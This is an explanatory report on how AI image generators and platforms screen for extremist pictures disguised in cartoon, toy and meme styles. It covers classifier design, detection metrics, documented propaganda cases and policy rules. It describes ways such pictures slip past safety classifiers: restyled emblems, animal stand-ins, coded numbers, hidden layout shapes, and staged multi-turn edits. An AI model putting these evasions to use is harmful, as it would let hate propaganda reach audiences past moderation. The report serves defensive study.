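# Detecting extremist content disguised in harmless visual styles in AI image generators

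## How image generators screen requests and pictures

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits pictures from a written request, sometimes combined with an uploaded picture. The companies that run these systems ban some kinds of pictures, including extremist propaganda. They rely heavily on software to enforce the bans because the volume of pictures leaves them few alternatives. People and businesses make more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image tools alone, according to *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools* (Mitchell, 2026).

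Suppose a user asks for a picture-book page showing friends cheering a small hero on a hill. The hero wears a bright coat with a badge bearing the emblem of an extremist organisation. Almost everything a program could measure, including the soft colours, the round faces and the absence of weapons or blood, suggests a harmless picture. The emblem may cover only a hundredth of the page. The friendly presentation is part of the violation, because making the wearer a hero is glorification, which means showing an extremist group, person or attack as admirable rather than merely depicting it. If the story's villain wore the same badge, the picture might well be permitted.

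### The path of a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes the checks in roughly the order they happen. (A system card is a developer's document describing a model's risks and safeguards.) Before the request for the picture-book page reaches the image model, a large language model compares it with OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses it if it appears to violate them. If the request passes, a monitor in the image system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all the text again along with any uploaded pictures. It checks them together because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary sentence can combine to produce a malicious edit. The generator draws the picture only after these checks. The same monitor then inspects the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

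A prompt classifier checks the written request before a picture is generated, and an output classifier checks the finished picture. Providers need both because harmless words can produce forbidden pictures, and requests that a text filter marks as unsafe can produce safe ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company found both problems while preparing that generator for release, and concludes that checks on the request were too weak to use alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that in standard mode, the image check alone caught 87.3% of violating pictures, while the two layers together caught 96.1%.

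The request check has changed considerably since 2023. For DALL·E 3, ChatGPT refused some requests, a moderation classifier and word blocklists screened for others, and ChatGPT then rewrote the request before passing it to the generator. OpenAI now describes a language model that evaluates the request against policy and a monitor it trained to reason about the user's intent. This should help detect disguised pictures, since a request for the picture-book page may contain no blocklisted words.

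Before training DALL·E 3, OpenAI filtered the most explicit material out of the training data, including pictures of some hate symbols. A generator trained on fewer pictures of these symbols presumably draws them less well. However, the filtering covered only some symbols, and a user who uploads a picture of a symbol gives the generator the example that its training data lacked.

Not every user faces the same checks. Developers who use OpenAI's current generators through its programming interface can set moderation to "low", which filters less strictly than the default. OpenAI noted in 2023 that the safeguards in ChatGPT and the programming interface differed in some cases and could give different results. Anyone reporting how well a generator's safeguards work therefore has to say which interface and moderation setting they tested.

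### Three kinds of output classifier

Different kinds of programs can judge a finished picture. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026), a study of hateful pictures with animal and toy characters, started with seven detectors of three kinds: a small classifier on top of an image encoder, commercial moderation services, and vision-language models.

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which act as coordinates on a map with hundreds of dimensions. The best-known encoder, CLIP, is paired with a text encoder that places text on the same map. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pictures and their captions, and moved every picture closer to its own caption and further from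 all the others in the batch. After many steps, pictures and text with the same meaning end up near each other. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat", which end up at almost the same spot. The picture-book page would probably land among captions about children's illustrations, which is one reason encoders miss restyled content.

To make a detector out of an encoder, a developer adds a small program, the "head", that reads the coordinates and classifies the picture. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image safety classifiers, describe this as the usual design before large models became popular. One widely used example, Q16, gives each picture the label of the nearer of two reference points on the map, one for acceptable pictures and one for unacceptable ones. The filter that comes with the image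 generator Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP, but with 20 sensitive concepts chosen by its makers, such as "nude" and "porn". The choice of concepts greatly affects what a detector flags. When Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, ran both on 39 pictures that openly showed a hate symbol, Q16 flagged 84.6% and the Stable Diffusion filter 23.1%.

Classifiers of this design are known to struggle with small details. OpenAI built DALL·E 3's output classifier for sexual imagery from an unmodified CLIP encoder and a small scoring model, and it did badly on pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To improve it, OpenAI made training pictures by pasting an offensive image over a fifth of a harmless one. It also began scoring three overlapping crops of each new picture and keeping the highest score. On 64 hard cases, many with a small offensive region, the share caught rose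 from 48.4% to 78.1%. An extremist badge on a coat poses a similar problem, but it can cover much less than a fifth of the picture, and the test contained no extremist emblems.

A company without its own detector can send pictures to a commercial moderation service, which returns scores for a fixed set of categories that varies by vendor. OpenAI's moderation guide marks the hate category as "Text only", so a picture sent without words always gets a hate score of 0. The service has no category for extremism. Its violence category does cover pictures, but the picture-book page shows no violence.

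Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a service that rates the severity of pictures as safe, low, medium or high. It gives a depiction of ISIS or al-Qaeda flags as an example of low-severity violence. If the service rates such pictures as described, a customer who blocks only medium and high severity would let through a picture of only a flag.

The classification scheme in Hive's *Visual Moderation* comes closest to addressing the picture-book problem. It has separate classes for Nazi symbols, the flags and symbols of terrorist organisations, Ku Klux Klan symbols and the Confederate flag. Hive states that the model classifies drawings and animations in the same way as photographs, but gives no measured recall on drawings to support this. The terrorism class excludes armed members of a group when no flag is in view, and altered or parody flags that no longer look much like the original.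 The classes record that a symbol is present regardless of whether the picture promotes it, so a museum poster and a recruiting poster can get the same score. Commercial services can also fail on much easier material. Chu and colleagues dropped two services from their study because neither caught any of 30 plainly hateful pictures of human beings.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text together and answers in text, so an operator can give it a picture and a written rule and ask whether the picture breaks the rule. *UnsafeBench* tested this with three increasingly firm instructions. The first asked only for "safe or unsafe", the second added a definition of the forbidden content, and the last told the model to set aside its own idea of what is unsafe. The models often replied in long sentences, so the researchers trained a smaller language model to sort the replies into safe,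 unsafe and uncertain. OpenAI's monitor is also a VLM.

An operator can give a VLM a written rule about glorifying extremism and change it without retraining the model. In principle, the VLM can distinguish a Nazi symbol worn by a hero from one worn by a villain, which a classifier with a single "Nazi symbols" class cannot. But VLMs are less distinct from the other kinds of filter than they seem. Many use a CLIP-type image encoder, and the language model cannot use any visual information the encoder loses.

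### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 break the rules. It flags 80 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 permitted pictures. Its recall, the share of violating pictures it catches, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of permitted pictures it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that break the rules, is 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

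So most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only 1% of permitted pictures. If just 10 of the 10,000 pictures broke the rules, the same detector would catch 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, and precision would fall to roughly 7%. Precision falls as violations become rarer, even though recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. At 3 billion pictures a week, nearly all of them presumably permitted, a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 30 million permitted pictures.

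How much a detector's test result shows depends on what the test set contained. The main detection test in *AnimalFarm* used 4,370 pictures, all hateful, so it could measure only recall. A program that flagged every picture would have scored 100%. A later experiment used 3,495 hateful and 3,650 harmless pictures, so it could also measure false alarms. But precision on an even mix will look far better than precision in daily use, where hateful pictures are rarer. Most detectors return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for blocking. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms.

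### Four disguises

Harmless-looking extremist pictures take at least four forms, and a check that copes with one of them can fail on another.

The picture-book page shows an overt symbol redrawn in a gentle style. Anyone who knows the emblem would recognise it, and it differs only in drawing style from the flags and tattoos a detector might have been trained on.

Another form of disguise uses animals or toys to stand in for people. These pictures need no emblem, because the costumes, the props and who does what to whom convey the meaning. Chu and colleagues note that Nazi propaganda drew Jewish people as rats and octopuses, and that AI-made pictures on TikTok have recently used monkeys and gorillas to mock Black people. Their study covers hatred of ethnic and religious groups, which overlaps with praise of extremist violence but is not the same thing.

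A coded symbol is a number, sign, phrase or character that insiders recognize as extremist and outsiders may not notice. In a cheerful scene it can pass for decoration, such as a number on a football shirt. More accurate visual recognition does not help much here. A detector may identify the number correctly and still have no basis for flagging it without information about what the number means and in which contexts.

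The last form is a shape hidden in the layout. Qu, Yang and colleagues define it as a combination of a harmless-looking scene and a message that is easier to see from a distance or after zooming out. In a well-known, innocuous example, the clothing of a crowd in a city street at night spells the word "OBEY". The written request can describe only the street, so a prompt classifier that checks only the words cannot detect the message. The picture check has the opposite problem from the one posed by a small badge, because the message is spread over the whole image.

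These forms can occur together, as when a toy animal wears a coded number. Measuring a detector's recall on toys and on numbers separately would not show its recall on the combination.

### Models outside a provider's control

All the checks on the request work only if it passes through a provider's computers. Requests to an open-weight model don't have to, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model at home, without a policy check or an account that someone could suspend. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with the model. Qu, Yang and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's built-in checker to make the 1,860 pictures for their study. When they turned it back on, it blocked only 3.0% of the pictures.

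Open models rarely refuse requests, even when another company hosts them. Chu and colleagues tested four open models through hosting companies, and the models returned a picture for 96% to 100% of text requests for hateful scenes, compared with 66.6% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.

The platforms where people post pictures from this source have to detect the extremist content themselves. A platform can use any of the three kinds of output classifier, read the caption and look at the account that posted the picture. It does not have the original request, which for the picture-book page might have named the organisation. OpenAI attaches origin data and an invisible watermark to its own pictures, and these can help a platform find out where a picture came from, but not whether the badge is extremist.

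## How extremists use cartoon, toy and meme styles

Propagandists used children's formats long before AI image generators existed. In 1936 the publishing house of Julius Streicher, who ran the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, published an antisemitic picture book by Elvira Bauer. Two years later it published *Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom"), in which a mother gathering mushrooms with her son tells him that Jewish people are like poisonous mushrooms, hard to tell from the good ones. Propaganda for adults also used animal imagery. Besides the rats and octopuses mentioned earlier, Chu and colleagues list parasites, and they cite research on a persistent association of Black people with apes.

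Most of the evidence about AI-made extremist content in these styles comes from monitoring groups, which search social media for it and describe what they find. Much of what they have found is video, but a single frame from most of these clips would be as hard for an output classifier to detect as a generated still image.

### Cartoon versions of Islamic State propaganda

*AI Caliphate* (Criezis, 2024), a study published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), examined 286 AI-made or AI-enhanced pictures from accounts that supported Islamic State (IS). Cartoon and anime was the most common style, followed by imitations of traditional painting. Abstract art was the least common.

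One account supplied 215 of the 286 pictures, so this ranking doesn't show what IS supporters in general prefer. Criezis found the account by tracing the source of similar cartoons, of masked fighters in front of a blurred IS flag, that kept appearing on different profiles. Because the search began with cartoons and led to the person making them, the sample was bound to contain many cartoons.

Many of the pictures also did not look harmless. Across all styles, 45% showed the IS flag, 44% portrayed executions and 33% portrayed terrorist attacks, so it cannot be assumed that every cartoon was an attempt to disguise extremist content.

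The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, tracked newer material on TikTok for six months. Its report *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) covers 150 videos from 71 accounts, with a total of more than 5.4 million views. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality, mass-produced AI content.) The researchers searched for the names of attackers and preachers and for related hashtags, and followed TikTok's recommendations. After a research account had watched five of these videos, TikTok began recommending more.

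Cartoons were only part of the collection. The most used formats were "fan cams" (which put an attacker in the stands at a football match), dance videos, and anime copies of official IS propaganda. One account posted 25 of the anime copies between June and August 2026. The copies that ISD reviewed from those months together drew about 137,000 views, or roughly 2.5% of the collection's total, while a single fan cam drew 187,000.

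Some makers did more than redraw the original. One user remade an IS video of prisoners drowning in a cage with characters from the children's series *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and with pigs in orange jumpsuits as the prisoners. The remake had 3,970 views, and another video by the same user had more than 34,500. The cage and the jumpsuits link the remake to the IS original. A viewer who doesn't know the original would probably see only a grim cartoon, and a classifier that can't recognise it would probably label the remake as one. According to ISD, IS supporters were already sharing SpongeBob memes in 2021, so generative AI did not start this practice.

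ISD sorts the people who make these videos into supporters of jihadist groups, fans of mass killers, and trolls with no particular ideology. This matters for a provider's rules because the same clip can come from an IS supporter or from someone who wants to upset people. ISD found all three groups sharing each other's videos.

VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares how different movements use AI pictures. It found that jihadists' AI content mostly avoided gore and human faces, and favoured symbolic animals such as lions and horses. Avoiding gore helps a picture get past moderation, but makers leave out faces because Salafi Islam does not permit depicting them. The young makers whom ISD followed seem to care much less about this rule, as their videos are full of attackers' faces. VOX-Pol found that the extreme right often put its attackers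 in cute scenes, such as the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch riding a child's pink bicycle. Makers typically added the number of people the attacker had killed.

There is less evidence about toys and products. ISD found fake crisp advertisements featuring a victim of an IS massacre in Iraq. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Generative Hate* describes images that show antisemitic stereotypes as collectable figurines, but adds that people usually generate images of such fake products to swindle buyers, with no hateful purpose. None of the monitoring groups has counted toy-style images.

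### Children's characters in Nazi roles

In the autumn of 2023, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were generating pictures of children's characters committing atrocities. Examples in *For the Lulz?* (Cauberghs, 2023) include SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center and Mickey Mouse as a concentration camp guard. One user posted instructions for making more and invited others to join in, calling it "propaganda for fun".

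Two years later, the same idea reached a far larger audience through Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, which OpenAI released on 30 September 2025. Within moments of opening the app, a reporter saw a video of SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus*. Users then reposted such clips on other platforms.

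The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Used To Spread Holocaust Denial and Glorify Hitler* lists Instagram like counts for some of these clips. A trailer for an invented Pixar film, with Hitler as a friendly camp counsellor, had more than 290,000 likes. A SpongeBob clip that turned Holocaust denial into a joke about a food order had over 80,000 in six days, and one of SpongeBob delivering a Hitler speech had around 70,000. The most popular clip on the list, with over 380,000 likes, used a real YouTuber's likeness in an antisemitic joke, so clips evidently did not need cartoon characters to reach a large audience.

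The trailer was still spreading well after the launch. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors online antisemitism, found versions of it on TikTok and YouTube. One included mock advertisements for merchandise, including the poison gas used in the death camps. OpenAI discontinued Sora in March 2026, but that does not remove the copies on other platforms. CyberWell found at least three TikTok accounts sharing antisemitic clips with the same Sora creator's watermark.

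CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) is the largest of these collections by number of posts. Its analysts used keywords, detection software and manual review to find 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X from January 2025 to February 2026. The posts had over 30 million views. About a third glorified, justified or called for violence against Jewish people, so the collection is closer to extremist propaganda than a general set of hateful jokes would be. CyberWell says fake children's-film trailers recur in the collection, but does not count how many of the 307 posts used a cartoon style. A few accounts also have a large effect on the totals. One Instagram user, who mostly made fake news broadcasts, produced 5.5% of the posts and received 18.6% of the views.

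### Racist animal videos on TikTok

Google released its video generator Veo 3 in May 2025, and TikTok users soon began posting short clips, apparently made with it, in which monkeys acted out racist stereotypes of Black people. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* reports that a clip of monkeys running wild in a restaurant had over 600,000 views, and one of monkeys climbing around an aeroplane cabin had 835,300. A clip of a monkey in a pink wig talking about its probation officer had 4 million, and one of a monkey fleeing a crashed car after a police chase had 5.3 million.

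Viewers easily understood the clips. One person commented under the restaurant video on how accurate the mannerisms were, which suggests that replacing people with animals hid very little from the intended audience.

The most-watched clip that Media Matters describes had 14.2 million views and showed human police officers, not animals. One officer opened fire on seeing a Black person. Most of the animal clips were racist mockery with no link to an extremist group. The closest to extremist propaganda showed Bigfoot, the ape-like creature of American folklore, wearing Ku Klux Klan robes and chasing a Black man.

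### How common the styles are

All these groups searched for offending material rather than taking a random sample of posts. They can therefore show that a style exists and that some examples reached millions of people, but not what share of extremist pictures use a cartoon style or what share of cartoon pictures are extremist. A provider would need both figures to decide how much effort to put into the problem, and the second to predict a detector's precision.

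Other extremists who use AI rarely use these styles. The Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) discusses three Instagram accounts that the group monitored in Germany in the second quarter of 2026. A far-right account with 24,000 followers preferred idealised pictures of proud blond people. An Islamist account with about 1,600 followers posted animated videos, but these were solemn stories of resistance with dramatic music. A conspiracy account with over 410,000 followers repeatedly posted a comic-style infographic about aircraft supposedly spraying chemicals. Three accounts are too few to estimate anything, but they illustrate why a search for cartoons will overstate how much extremists rely on them.

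The pictures' effect on viewers is also unclear. Views and likes measure exposure and approval, not whether anyone's beliefs changed. A like might come from a neo-Nazi, a teenager who enjoys shocking jokes, or someone who missed the reference. *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, nevertheless classes a set of cartoonish videos as having already caused harm. The entry is itself AI-generated, and it bases that classification on people posting and watching the videos.

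### Why makers choose a harmless style

Researchers often suggest that extremists use cartoons to reach young people. In at least one case this was plainly the aim. ICSVE, a research centre on violent extremism, describes an animated series for children, with two teenage heroes, that a media group supporting IS released during Ramadan. The intended audience is less clear for the fake film trailers that CyberWell documented and for an antisemitic audio clip that it found attached to nearly 60,000 TikTok videos, many of them about games such as Roblox and Minecraft. Many adults play these games as well as children, and none of the monitoring groups reports the viewers' ages.

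The makers' own liking for the style would explain much of this equally well. ISD describes the makers in its study as young themselves, and people who grew up with SpongeBob memes tend to make them. Like a popular illustrator of any other subject, a maker in Criezis's study apparently cared about the audience's taste, and polled followers on which AI art styles they liked and what they wanted to see next.

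The same styles are common on these platforms. Kapwing, a video-editing company, looked at 10,742 TikTok videos and found that 59% of what the app showed to new accounts was AI slop (Constantin, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, 2026). Under one hashtag for children's cartoons, humans had made only three of 100 videos (The News International, *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds*, 2026). Extremists on TikTok therefore probably post AI cartoons too.

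*AI-generated pet videos win over young Chinese viewers* (Li, 2026) describes a maker with no political purpose. She began making cartoon-style cat videos because she enjoyed watching them, and gained about 154,000 followers. She later switched to a more realistic style, partly because she thought it would bring in more commercial work. Makers of racist videos can have similar incentives. *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025) found some gaining followers and earning money through the platform.

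Humour lets makers answer objections by saying that the content was only a joke. Cauberghs argues that extremists use it deliberately to make hate acceptable to people whom open propaganda would repel. The evidence for this is better than the evidence about age, because some of it comes from the makers' own captions, in which they seem to expect objections. CyberWell found posts labelled "satire", "dark humor" and "for educational purposes". People who posted the monkey videos on TikTok often attributed the stereotype to the AI, claiming that they had asked it for an average scene or wondering what it was trying to say.

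Still, people label jokes as jokes when they have nothing to hide, and a caption could provide the same excuse for a realistic video. Some people may have made early Sora clips simply to test the generator's limits. 404 Media points out that users and journalists always do this with a new generator, and a beloved cartoon character in a Nazi uniform is an obvious way to do it.

For a provider, the most important explanation is that the style gets pictures past moderation. ISD reports that the anime copies of IS propaganda appear to evade moderation, but that the reason "remains unclear". VOX-Pol argues that banal scenes make extremist content harder to detect. Neither compares how often platforms removed cartoon and realistic versions of the same material.

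Criezis's study offers some evidence that style is not the main method of evasion. In about 22% of the pictures, the flag was blurred or covered with a sticker. The main account did this widely on Instagram but posted unobscured versions on Pinterest and Pixiv, an art-sharing site. When the maker worried about moderators, they covered the symbol. A cartoon style alone was apparently not enough protection, and the maker used it even where protection seemed unnecessary.

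CyberWell's removal figures indirectly suggest the opposite. Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that explicitly glorified, justified or called for violence against Jewish people, but the published totals imply that they removed only about 52% of the rest. The posts that stayed online tended to rely on coded language, humour, disclaimers and stereotypes, so looking less violent does seem to help posts avoid removal. However, removal rates also ranged from 88.2% on TikTok to 20% on X, and a cartoon of Hitler committing murder could be classed as explicitly violent or grouped with the rest.

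Weak enforcement could partly explain why the videos stayed online, regardless of their style. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* blames platforms for gutting their moderation operations. In ISD's study, 42 of the 71 accounts were still active on 2 September 2026 and none were left six days later, so the videos could evidently be identified once someone looked.

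Pictures with a hidden shape are the best evidence that some makers want to evade detection, because someone who simply liked landscapes would have no reason to hide a jihadist leader in one. Cauberghs notes that even in these pictures, the concealment is also an inside joke. Cartoons may often evade detection without their makers intending it. Chu and colleagues found that detectors miss many hateful scenes with animal characters, and this happens whether or not the maker chose the style to evade moderation.

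## Deciding which pictures break the rules

Developers must write down which pictures a detector should flag before they can train or test it. The operator of a VLM needs a rule to put in its instructions, and testers can't measure recall unless each test picture has a correct answer. A ban on pictures made to promote extremism would depend on the maker's intent, but the same picture can come from an Islamic State supporter, a troll or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda.

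### Evidence of intent

Users sometimes state a purpose in their written request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example involving text. A model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user asks for it. It should refuse the same calculation if the user adds that they are building the bomb and need to buy enough explosives. By this reasoning, a provider could let most users generate a plain extremist flag but refuse someone who says it is for recruitment leaflets.

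People with bad intentions can leave them out of their requests or invent a lesson plan. In this version of the document, since replaced, OpenAI told the model to assume good intentions when the purpose was unclear, and never to ask about the purpose in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would probably achieve little anyway, since users can easily lie.

The finished picture is the best evidence of what viewers will see. If it shows a crowd cheering a man in an SS uniform, a provider can call that glorification without knowing what the maker wanted. But the picture doesn't show the caption someone will add when posting it, or the rest of a book it illustrates, in which the man might be a spy in a stolen uniform.

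Earlier messages matter most when a user builds a picture in stages. In a conversational test, Chu and colleagues first asked the generator to replace the people in a hateful picture with animals or toys, then asked only for different poses. A classifier given only the second message would have almost no reason to flag it. The conversation can also help innocent users, for example by showing that a picture of a Nazi rally is part of a long discussion of a history lesson. However, ChatGPT cuts conversations that are too long for the model to process, so early evidence can be lost.

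Account history can reveal a pattern. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user with every image request, so that repeated abuse can be traced to one person. If someone has requested fifty heroic portraits of mass killers, another such request is probably deliberate. But a new account has no history, and a museum illustrator might request as many swastikas as a neo-Nazi.

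A workable rule has to describe the picture, not the person who made it. Evidence from outside the picture can help with judging unclear pictures and deciding whether to suspend the account.

### Banning the symbol or banning the praise

A symbol rule bans certain symbols wherever they appear. A glorification rule allows the symbols and bans only pictures that glorify extremism.

The best argument for a symbol rule is that people can apply it consistently. The maker of a cheerful cartoon can dispute whether its hero is admirable, or say the cartoon is a joke, but would find it much harder to dispute whether the hero's badge is a swastika. Software can also enforce the rule with a simple classifier, such as Hive's, that records which symbols are present.

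The symbols may also do harm regardless of what their maker thinks of them. *Strafgesetzbuch section 86a*, an online reference article on the German law discussed below, quotes a court ruling that young people who grow up with Nazi symbols could get used to them and become easier to manipulate. If the court was right, picture books and toys are a particular worry, because children may see the symbol many times before learning what it stands for.

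But a symbol rule also bans much history teaching, religious art and satire, and it misses praise that uses no symbol. The picture of the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle, mentioned in the previous section, would pass if it contained no listed symbol.

A glorification rule bans that picture and allows the history lesson, because it targets what most people object to. It also needs less updating, since a picture that celebrates a massacre breaks the rule even if nobody has added the responsible group's new emblem to a list.

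Someone has to judge whether a picture presents its subject as admirable, and harmless styles make this harder. In a news photograph, a smiling, brightly lit man with a crowd around him looks like someone the photographer wants us to admire. In a picture book, nearly every character looks like that, sometimes including the villain, so the same cues are weaker evidence of admiration.

### What providers' policies say

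OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E generators, as Qu and colleagues quote it in *UnsafeBench*, used to list "hateful symbols" as forbidden content, along with negative stereotypes and comparisons of groups to animals or objects.

In March 2025 OpenAI moved to a rule against glorifying extremism. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allows hateful symbols in a "critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as the pictures don't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. OpenAI still tried to prevent propaganda and recruitment material, and applied stricter protections to users it believed to be under 18.

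The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports the reasoning of Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI. Jang argued that AI lab employees should not decide what people may create. OpenAI considers some educational and cultural uses of the swastika legitimate. The article suggests that competition and political pressure in the United States may also have influenced the rules.

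The system did not always follow the looser rule. OpenAI tested the new generator on violent, abusive and hateful imagery, using requests from human testers who were trying to get around the safeguards. The full system produced forbidden pictures in about 5% of cases and wrongly refused about 20% of permitted requests. Without the chat model's refusals, both figures were between 8% and 9%. The test also covered subjects such as gore, so its results do not show how often a teacher who asked for a swastika got one.

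The current public rules are much less specific. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", but do not mention symbols, praise or propaganda. After Sora 2 launched, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism complained that OpenAI's usage policies did not explicitly prohibit targeted hate. The current text still mentions hate only in connection with violence.

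These terms are for users, though, and OpenAI's monitors work from more detailed content policies. In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI scores hate and extremism as separate categories but defines neither. It also lists religious satire among the things it should guard against, so users cannot assume that satire is always acceptable. Neither the terms nor the system card withdraws the March 2025 permission, which remains the clearer public statement of where OpenAI draws the line on symbols.

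Other companies draw the line elsewhere. The Decoder reported in 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on image generation. That describes the product's behavior, and xAI's written rules may have been stricter. Hive, which sells detection rather than generation, effectively offers a symbol rule. Customers who want a glorification rule have to add their own judgement about whether an image expresses praise.

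### Section 86a of the German criminal code

German law started with a rule about symbols, and German courts have had to decide many of the cases that a provider would face. Section 86a makes it a crime to use the symbols of unconstitutional organisations in public. *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, gives swastikas, SS runes, the Hitler salute and the slogan "Sieg Heil" as examples. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person supports the organisation, because the offence exists to keep the symbols taboo, whatever they are used for.

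Courts have narrowed the offence to protect free speech. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice considered products for the punk scene that showed swastikas crossed out, crushed by a boot or thrown into a bin. It ruled them legal because they obviously and unambiguously opposed Nazism. A viewer has to be able to recognise the opposition at first sight, and opposition that is merely probable does not count.

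Later decisions depended heavily on details. A court in Kiel accepted a post that equated the symbol of the SA, the Nazi stormtroopers, with that of the anti-fascist movement Antifa. The post was meant to express contempt for Antifa, and the court reasoned that the comparison could only express contempt if the person sharing it despised the SA too.

Bavaria's highest regional court was stricter with two drawings. One combined the European Union flag with a swastika. In the other, a caricature, a soldier associated with Israel looked into a mirror and saw a soldier with a swastika armband. The court found that if a picture was designed for longer reflection, its opposition could not be clear at first sight. Some legal commentators conclude that irony and elaborate metaphors can have the same problem.

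The law also has an explicit exception, the social adequacy clause. It covers civic education, resistance to unconstitutional movements, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current events or history, and similar purposes. An artist whose opposition to Nazism is not obvious may still have a defence under this clause.

With these exceptions, German law allows many of the same pictures as OpenAI's 2025 rule. They differ mainly on pictures whose meaning is unclear. In Germany, using the symbol is a crime unless the opposition is obvious or one of the listed purposes applies, while OpenAI allows the symbol unless the picture clearly praises extremism. A cartoon that might be either mockery or admiration could therefore be illegal to display in Germany and still comply with OpenAI's rule. Disguised propaganda is often ambiguous in this way, so whether a provider allows or bans the symbol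 by default will probably decide more of these cases than its list of exceptions.

### One symbol in four pictures

The table applies both rules to four pictures that contain a swastika. The last column is a rough guess at how German law would treat someone who displayed the picture publicly.

| Picture | Symbol rule | Glorification rule | Section 86a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic about the Holocaust | Block | Allow | Probably legal, as art or history |
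| Colouring page of a Buddhist temple | Block, unless the rule exempts religious use | Allow | Presumably legal |
| Anti-Nazi satire | Block | Allow, if the mockery is recognisable | Legal if the opposition is obvious, otherwise dependent on the art exception |
| Admired hero of a picture book | Block | Block | Probably illegal |

A comic about the Holocaust has to show the perpetrators, and some of them will look confident and triumphant. A detector that checks a single panel could misclassify it as a heroic portrait. The provider can read the request, which might describe the whole story, but a platform where someone later posts the panel cannot.

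A person can easily tell that the temple colouring page is harmless, because the swastika was a religious symbol in Asia long before the Nazis adopted it. A provider could try to write a symbol rule that allows the page by banning only the Nazi version, a tilted black swastika in a white circle on a red background. But a colouring page has no colours, so a detector could use only the angle and the surrounding scene.

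Satire is probably the hardest of the four, because satirists often pretend to admire their targets. A parody of Nazi children's books might contain nothing detectable except a lovable Hitler and a happy crowd. The invented film trailer with Hitler as a friendly camp counsellor, described in the previous section, presents the same difficulty. Some people who liked it may have seen a joke about Hitler, and others a joke at the expense of his victims. A glorification rule needs to specify what happens when both readings are reasonable.

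Both rules ban the picture-book hero, but a detector can enforce the symbol rule by finding a small badge, while the glorification rule also requires it to work out that the wearer is the hero. If the maker removes the badge and dresses the hero as a known attacker, the symbol rule no longer applies, and the detector has to recognise the attacker.

### How far trained people agree

If careful people who know the rule disagree about a picture, it is unclear what the right answer for a detector would be. Three studies mentioned earlier measured agreement between the people who labelled their pictures. Their main figures are 96.0%, 0.783 and 0.47, but these cannot be compared directly.

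The 96.0% comes from *AnimalFarm*, where Chu and colleagues had at least two annotators label each of 13,124 generated pictures as hateful or not. It is raw agreement, the share of pictures that the first two annotators labelled the same way. Raw agreement can be high even when people label almost at random, if one label is much more common than the other.

Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would occur by chance, given how often the annotators used each label:

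kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two annotators.

In *AnimalFarm*, about 95% of the labels from the first two annotators were "hateful". Two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree on about 91% of the pictures. The annotators agreed on 96.0%, only a little over half of the way from 91% to 100%, so Chu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, which works in nearly the same way as kappa, of 0.562. If half of the labels had been "hateful", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 96.0% would have given an alpha of 0.92.

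In the published counts, at least one of the first two annotators considered 885 pictures harmless, but both did so for only 364 of them. They rarely disagreed about explicit props such as a noose. Most disagreements concerned the ambiguous cues that disguised extremist pictures rely on, such as a choice of colour or an animal's clothing.

Even these agreement figures may be too high, because the annotators saw the original human version of each scene before labelling and so knew which stereotype to look for. Someone who comes across the cat version on TikTok has no such help, and the study did not measure how much people would agree without it.

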